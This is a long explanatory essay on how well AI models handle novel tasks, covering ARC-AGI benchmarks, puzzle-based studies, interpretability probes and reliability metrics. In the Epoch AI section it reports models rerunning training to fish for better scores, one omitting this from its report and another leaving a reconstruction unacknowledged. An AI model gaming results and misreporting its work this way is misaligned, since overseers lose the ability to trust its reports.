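The children did no better than most of the models on ordinary letters, but changing the alphabet did not hurt their performance. This pattern is more informative than the gap between adults and models because it separates general skill at the puzzles from the ability to apply a rule to new material. Ignorance of the new alphabet's order does not fully explain the models' drop in performance, since Claude 3.5 could name a symbol's neighbours about as well as a letter's, yet did much worse on the symbol analogies.

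The best models now do much better with scrambled alphabets than the 2024 results showed. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) ran the scrambled-alphabet test from Webb's group on five recent models. GPT-5.4 scored 99% when the letters in each string were neighbours and 97% when they were two places apart. Humans had averaged 51.5% on the harder version. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 fell from 59% to 29.5%, so the weakness persists in some models. Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet from a published benchmark, which may have been in the newer models' training data.

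### When a test hides ability

Webb's argument about counting is an example of a more general worry. Psychologists who test young children or animals try to avoid auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A child who understands a story may fail a test on it because the questions are too long. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies the idea to AI. Beger and colleagues also cite a 2020 article by Chaz Firestone on performance and competence in comparisons of people and machines.

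A trivial demand, such as output format, can affect a model's score. In the ConceptARC study, an answer counted only if the model wrote the grid in the requested format. When Beger and colleagues also accepted grids with extra brackets or commas, Claude Sonnet 4's score on text tasks without tools rose from 60% to 72.5% and o3's did not change, so punctuation accounted for much of the apparent gap between the two models.

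The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to ten tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room to write out any steps. They also gave the models two advantages, an extra worked example and the best of five prompts. A fair comparison may require different conditions, since a child needs to see the Greek letters and a language model may do better with their names. But each difference could explain the result, so the researchers have to rule it out.

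A much more public dispute began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

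Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

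*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a reply from the same month, blamed the tests. Its human author, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes these objections:

1. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed.
2. The models had to write out every move, and long solutions did not fit within their output limits.
3. The length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

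The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive where it applies, because a score of zero on an impossible puzzle doesn't measure the solver's ability. The point about difficulty is also sound, since the Tower of Hanoi has a simple method that someone can repeat for thousands of moves, whereas a short river crossing may take a lot of searching. The reply recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a program that prints the moves, so that a test can "distinguish reasoning from typing".

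Output limits can explain only some of the failures. A solution for 20 disks has over a million moves and could not fit into the models' 64,000 tokens, so a model might reasonably stop early if it could predict this. But the checkers puzzle needs only (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour, which is 120 moves for ten of each. That fits easily, so failures on checkers need some other explanation.

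Apple found that giving the models an explicit method for solving a puzzle did not help them. This should have helped a lot if their difficulty had been discovering the method, so it seems more likely that they could not carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to keep track of the disks in their heads, and we would not conclude that they had misunderstood the rules. Such mistakes are still a serious fault in a system that has to carry out the procedure unaided.

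### Rules that people would not use

Even a fair test does not settle how to judge a model that reaches the right answer by a rule no person would choose. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, and they accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in science.

The ConceptARC data allow a rough check of how well a model's stated rules work beyond the examples that suggested them. The published percentages imply that when o3, working on text and with Python, stated the intended rule, it produced the right grid for about 264 of 275 puzzles (96%). When it stated an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration, it was right on about 76 of 137 (55%). Its grids matched its stated rules 98% of the time, so most of these errors came from the rules rather than from misapplying them. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%.

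Those unintended rules were therefore defective because they failed on the next grid, not because they differed from a person's. GPT-4's method for the scrambled alphabet was also unlike a person's, since no child would write a program to number the letters, but the program works for any alphabet in any order. If understanding "next" means being able to apply it wherever there is an order, converting letters into positions captures much of the concept. Claude's rule about the second smallest number does not capture "middle" at all, because a change of colour can break it.

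A rule that works in many cases can still cause trouble if people have to predict where it will fail. Someone who watched Claude pick the middle cell several times in a row would expect it to handle new colours, and would have no reason to check.

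## Tests on tasks the system has never seen

ConceptARC imitates the grid puzzles of François Chollet, an AI researcher who proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, rather than skill itself. If two players are equally good at a board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A test of intelligence therefore needs tasks that nobody could have practised.

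Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) has its own rule and only a few examples, which leaves little to memorise. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles, and language models did poorly until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for those in the first test. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 98.5% on the first test and the best model at 95.8% on the second.

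By then the puzzles may no longer have been new to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt did not give them or mention ARC. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model was trained on plenty of ARC data. The foundation also suspects that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the tests required little new reasoning. Keeping the test puzzles private does not prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones.

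### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Only 25 are public, and the private ones are deliberately different from them. The games come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 25, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, or that one thing can be inside another.

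In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player any of this. Eight of the eleven people who tried it finished every level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models from spring 2026, both of which scored below 0.5%. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen the other key dip the container in paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

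In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves after wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines, and Opus failed as it kept clicking. Its first-level success, like some of the correct ConceptARC answers, came from a wrong rule, but here the next level revealed the error.

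### Counting moves

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. For each level that the model finishes,

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 earns (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. No model can earn 1% this way on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number. Squaring the ratio penalises a system that tries everything until something works. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The model's internal reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes.

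At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best player's performance. One lucky run could make that baseline almost impossible to match, so in April ARC Prize switched to the median player's performance and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time. The much higher scores of the autumn would probably be somewhat lower against the original baseline.

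ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of about ten people finished each game. In the published records for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The median for a level also leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. A model that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than a typical member of the public.

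### From under 1% to 100%

Progress in 2026 was very fast:

| Date | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Keeps its reasoning |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not given |
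| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not given |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not given |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Keeps its reasoning |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms the setup for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's list gives one score per model without naming the setup. For GPT-6, it gives the higher figure. The other scores near 100% may also come from the more generous setup, so comparing them with the scores from July would be a mistake.

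Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated some of the tasks into algebra. GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. One of its plans, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. This looks like a modest world model.

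ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort and in the setup that kept its reasoning, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that people would still need fewer actions than AI even if AI learned to finish the games.

### What a fair test allows

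In the standard setup, a simple program shows the model each new picture and passes on the model's next action. After every move, the model loses all its reasoning except what it wrote in its notes.

On July 29, OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it off. With both switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same setup for every model, without special settings from its developer. By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result.

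ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of software built around a model, because people can put their own solutions into it. Researchers at Duke University built such software using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a different game, but left it at 0% on another. Custom software can also help a great deal on private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card and reached 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, a useful practice that a person had devised.

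OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. A person also keeps a train of thought from one move to the next, and would do badly too if they lost it after every move and had only written notes. An oddity in Astra's scores supports OpenAI's side. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. One plausible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning works things out in its visible reply, and so keeps more of its work. In the other setup, the effort level hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none.

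The setup that keeps the reasoning is therefore the better comparison with people. The standard score is still useful, since a system on a long job has to decide what is worth writing down, but scores from the two setups should not be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

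The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best standard run. It cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but it cost much more per game.

A more serious problem for Chollet's definition is that the score leaves out everything a model learned beforehand. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would be like the player who had already played ten million games. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and unlike the public ones. This precaution makes memorised solutions unlikely, but it can't rule out broader practice at games of this kind.

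ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of life has neither. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, largely agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was pleased to see a model build explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had urged for nearly a decade, but he called the robustness of this ability the key open question.

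### One rule, five uses

Finishing a game, or solving a puzzle, is only one use of its rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, returned to ARC-AGI-1 to see whether models could use a puzzle's rule in other ways. From the same examples, and in a separate session each time, a model had to:

1. write a program that carries out the rule
2. judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
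3. make up a new pair that follows it
4. repair a pair that breaks it
5. work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of 50 newly written puzzles.

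These figures look worse than they are, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵) if its results were independent. We also have no human figure to compare them with. Beger and colleagues kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members could solve it in the usual way, but they did not measure how people do on the other five tests.

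One check of whether the variety of tests mattered used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took each of the five different tests once, and in 20.2% when it took a single kind of test five times. Most of the failures in this check could therefore have come from ordinary unreliability, and only a small part from the change of task.

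The second test gives stronger evidence that the models grasp the rules only loosely. When the new pairs included mistakes that people had made or devised for the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of these mistakes as correct. Such mistakes often come from a rule close to the right one, so a solver has to know the exact rule to reject them. Some may be defensible, though, because a small set of examples can fit more than one rule.

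PotARCin is consistent with the autumn results on ARC-AGI-3. Three of the five models it tested were among those that scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and Beger and colleagues mostly ran them at low reasoning effort. It is not known how GPT-6 Astra would do on the five tests.

### Inventing a method

Research often requires finding a method that nobody has written down. The group Epoch AI tested whether models could do this by asking them to match a recent human invention they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, but no internet access.

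Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjustment for how much the method slowed training and for gains that came from elsewhere. Sol seems to have reached this result by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

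Newer models still did not match SDPO, even though their training data probably included descriptions of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. These models struggled to make a known idea work, so coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

However, this is only one task, and the human standard is demanding because Epoch AI chose a published success after the fact. Many capable researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good, though nobody has measured how many. The result is good evidence that these models could not replace the best human work on this problem, but much weaker evidence that they are worse at inventing methods than a typical researcher. The misleading reports are a separate fault that would matter even if the methods had worked.

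### Which kinds of novelty

The best AI systems can start a game they have never seen, work out its rules and goal, and win in fewer moves than most of the people who finished it. The general claim that AI cannot handle novelty is therefore no longer true. As recently as March, every leading model failed at these games, which was a strong argument for the claim.

Many AI systems lack this ability. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at the older puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3, although a different setup might have helped.

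Novel tasks are difficult in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on the games in the standard setup and failed to invent a good training method. Its success seems to depend on how it finds out whether it is right. A proof either works or doesn't, and a game gives feedback after every move. A training run is slow and expensive, and its score varies by chance, so a bad idea can look like a good one for a while. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that agents now make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify.

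Epoch's test had a numerical score, so the difference is one of degree. But the difference suggests why a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how a system would handle an unfamiliar illness. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a treatment was right, and cannot undo it.

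## Evidence from inside the models

Testing a model, even on a completely new task, shows only what it does. To find out how it reaches its answers, researchers can examine the numbers inside the network, which anyone with the model's weights can record and change.

### Probes and interventions

A language model turns each part of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates the list. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as which chess piece is on a particular square. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact.

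Recovering the board position from a model's activations with a probe does not prove that the model tracks the position. A list of chess moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from activations that merely recorded the moves. The model may also not use this information.

A probe might compute the information itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results. To test whether the model uses the information, they change its activations until the probe's output changes, continue the model's computation from there, and see whether the model's output changes to match.

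### A board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model received no board or rules and was not told which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with a particular opening move, did almost as well (0.02%) on games that began with it.

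A probe could read the board from the model's activations with errors on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. The researchers then edited the activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's output changed for one square. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal moves as errors. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

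The model's predictions therefore depended on an internal representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". This helps explain why the simplest probes in the original study, which looked for black and white instead, had error rates above 20%. A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong concept.

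Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface patterns. But Othello is a very favourable case, with exact rules, 64 squares and an unlimited supply of games.

### The taxi that got lost

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time.

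The model nevertheless handled detours poorly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A model trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations and roads that would have to pass over other roads. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not seem to explain these flaws. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

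Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. In one intervention, they changed the model's activations to "teleport" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. The model's next move was correct for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

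The model's mistakes came from losing track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in relatively few dimensions. On unusually long trips, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a different one can take over, so the model makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

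The models that learned from short routes are a different matter:

| Training routes | Intersections a probe could identify at least 90% of the time | Streets a probe could recover | Trips completed despite hostile detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that a model can navigate well without a good map, but wrong about the random-walk model, whose map they made famous. That model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. A model with a bad map would produce much the same routes, so behaviour alone could not show which kind of map the model had.

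### Planets without gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why, using a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already relies on the law.

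The model's answers were poor. A search for the formula that best fitted them gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. A control model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. A model given 100 past positions then learned the dimensions of the ellipse, while one given only the last two encoded the force almost perfectly. They relied on probes here, which showed that the model encoded the force but not that it used it.

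The model that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions than the one that encoded forces. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding the underlying reality, because training for accuracy alone would favour fitting ellipses. An ellipse captures something real about an orbit, but it can't be used to predict how the orbit would change if a second star passed by.

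### How a small model becomes jagged

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows uneven ability arising in a model simple enough to follow from start to finish. The task is the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid, using the one empty square, until they are in order. Bhatia went through these steps:

1. Invent a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved".
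2. Write each puzzle as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, then the number of each tile that moves, then the full stop.
3. Generate a million random boards and have an ordinary program solve them all.
4. Train a small language model from scratch to predict the next symbol in these sentences.
5. Give it new boards and let it play the move it rates most probable.

The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new puzzles, some of which took dozens of moves. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a blocked tile, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

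The cause is the training data. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A random sample of a million boards will therefore probably contain none of these easy ones. Unlike people, who find a puzzle hard if it takes many moves, this model does poorly when the starting board is unlike those in its training data.

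Yet the model had, in a sense, been trained on boards one move from the solution a million times, because every solution passes through one. But these boards always came after a long list of moves, never as the opening 16 symbols. A solver that kept track of the board would treat the two cases alike. The model's failure suggests that it did not keep track, but the taxi study is a reason not to conclude too much from behaviour. The model might represent the board correctly and go wrong only in choosing a move.

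### Tracing a changed answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied similar methods to rewording. In April 2026, they gave three small open models 677 arithmetic word problems, each in two versions. The second version either had new names or wrote the numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip whenever a model solved the original but not the new version:

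| Model | All flips | New names | New number format | Failures repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The last column comes from activation patching. Han and colleagues ran a model on the original problem and saved its activations. They then ran it on the reworded problem and, at one layer, replaced the activations for the changed words with the saved ones. If this restores the right answer, the effect of the rewording must pass through that point. Patching one layer usually restored the right answer in Llama. In the other two models, no single layer was enough, so the effect seems to spread along many paths.

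Tracing a failure through a model did not make it easy to fix. The best general repair, which added a standard correction to the activations, fixed 12.2% of Llama's flipped answers, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

The flip rates are surprisingly high compared with the results in GSM-Symbolic, where many models lost only a few points when both names and numbers changed. This is partly because a flip count ignores answers that went from wrong to right, so it overstates the net loss. The tracing is useful mainly for showing that three models of similar size can fail in similar ways for different internal reasons.

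### Circuits in larger models

A circuit is a set of connected parts in a network that together carry out a procedure. To find circuits, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of a language model with a substitute that is easier to interpret. Researchers can then follow which features (internal patterns that stand for something recognisable) activate which others as the model produces an answer.

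Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a medical example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms in the prompt had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a competing diagnosis. The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the prompt, so Claude's first answer relied on more than a direct association between the prompt's words and visual disturbances.

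Arithmetic is a good test of whether models follow general procedures or rely on many local rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and makes answers that fit it more likely. One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 4 and 6.

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 also combines partial rules. One path estimates that the answer is around 92, while another uses the 6 and 9 to compute the last digit, 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5; an estimate of 89 would give 85. A model that adds this way can be accurate without carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

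Other evidence points to a more general mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann report a finding by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The neurons represent numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on a circle with 20 positions, each falls in a different place.

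Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models also use many of the same neurons whether a calculation appears in symbols, Python code or a word problem. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in Llama 3 8B, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activity came from late layers, where the answer is already forming, so they may partly have been copying the answer itself. The result is therefore good evidence that the formats share a final stage of processing, but weaker evidence about where the failures begin.

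*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. However, the two views are closer than they sound, because a circle with ten positions is in effect a rule about the last digit, and enough such rules together can pick out every sum in a given range. Brittleness depends on whether the rules cover all the cases and whether the model applies them every time.

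### Understanding by degree and domain

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands a subject to the extent that it has circuits that reflect how the subject works, it uses them reliably when they apply, and they determine its answers. The random-walk taxi model meets the first condition very well but falls short on the second. On this view, understanding is specific to a task and a range of cases. Claude's preeclampsia circuit is little evidence that Claude understands kidney disease, or even that it would use the same circuit for a differently worded case.

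The definition fits the evidence better than a single yes or no on whether a model understands, though Searle would say that a circuit is just more symbol shuffling. Othello-GPT represents nearly all of the board, and the models that fitted ellipses capture the shape of an orbit but not its cause. The definition also allows for models that can do the same task in several ways. Queloz and Beckmann cite a search of GPT-2 by Chen and colleagues (2026), which found multiple circuits that had little in common but could each perform the same task. Finding a good circuit behind one answer therefore does not guarantee that the same circuit produced the next answer.

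The small models show that predicting sequences can produce an accurate internal model of a game or a city, and that near-perfect scores can also occur without one. They are much weaker evidence of how often either happens in frontier models, which learn from far more varied material. Variety mattered a great deal in the taxi models, which formed a good map when trained on random walks but not when trained on shortest routes. A frontier model has probably also read the rules of the 15 puzzle, which Bhatia's model never saw.

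Model size alone is also a poor guide. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk model lost its place a third as often as the large one, although its map was no better.

Reasoning models are harder still to trace, because each trace explains the choice of only one piece of text and these models may write thousands before they answer. A mistake at one step can disappear at the next or spread to later ones. Outsiders also cannot inspect the weights of the leading commercial models. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most capable model traced here, dates from 2024, and its developer traced it using a substitute model that only approximates it. Most users of frontier models therefore cannot check which circuit produced an answer, and have to judge a model by how consistently it answers similar questions correctly.

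## Repeated trials: how often a model fails what it can do

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, favouring the more probable pieces. It can therefore answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Most published scores do not show how often this happens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks commercial models, says in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that it runs a set of 40 hard physics problems five times but reports pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. A model that solves two of the problems in all five runs gets the same 5% as one that solves ten of them only once each.

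### Two models with the same score

Suppose that two models each score 98% on a benchmark. An erratic model has a 2% chance of failing any question on any attempt. A consistent model always fails the same 2% of the questions and never fails the others. Repeated attempts separate them:

| Model | One attempt | At least 1 success in 4 (pass@4) | 4 successes in 4 (pass^4) | 16 successes in 16 (pass^16) |
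|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 98% | over 99.99% | 92.2% | 72.4% |
| Consistent | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

For the erratic model, pass@k is 1 − 0.02ᵏ and pass^k is 0.98ᵏ, so the gap widens with every extra attempt. For the consistent model, both stay at 98%.

Which model is more useful depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success, and should prefer the erratic model because it can solve everything eventually. A company that wants to run one task every day should prefer the consistent model, since a trial run would reveal whether the model can do that task. Taking a majority vote over three runs would cut the erratic model's error rate from 2% to about 0.1%, but would not help the consistent model.

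### An exam of easy questions

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which scores models on repeated attempts at elementary questions. Its 544 prompts test 20 basic abilities, such as counting objects, doing simple sums and following a formatting instruction. The prompts come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

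Kelly and colleagues define reliability as whether a model consistently produces correct outputs, and measure it with a score called family pass^4. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. With six runs, pass^4 is usually estimated as the share of the 15 possible sets of four runs that contain no mistakes. A single wrong answer appears in ten of those sets, so it lowers a prompt's estimated pass^4 to one third.

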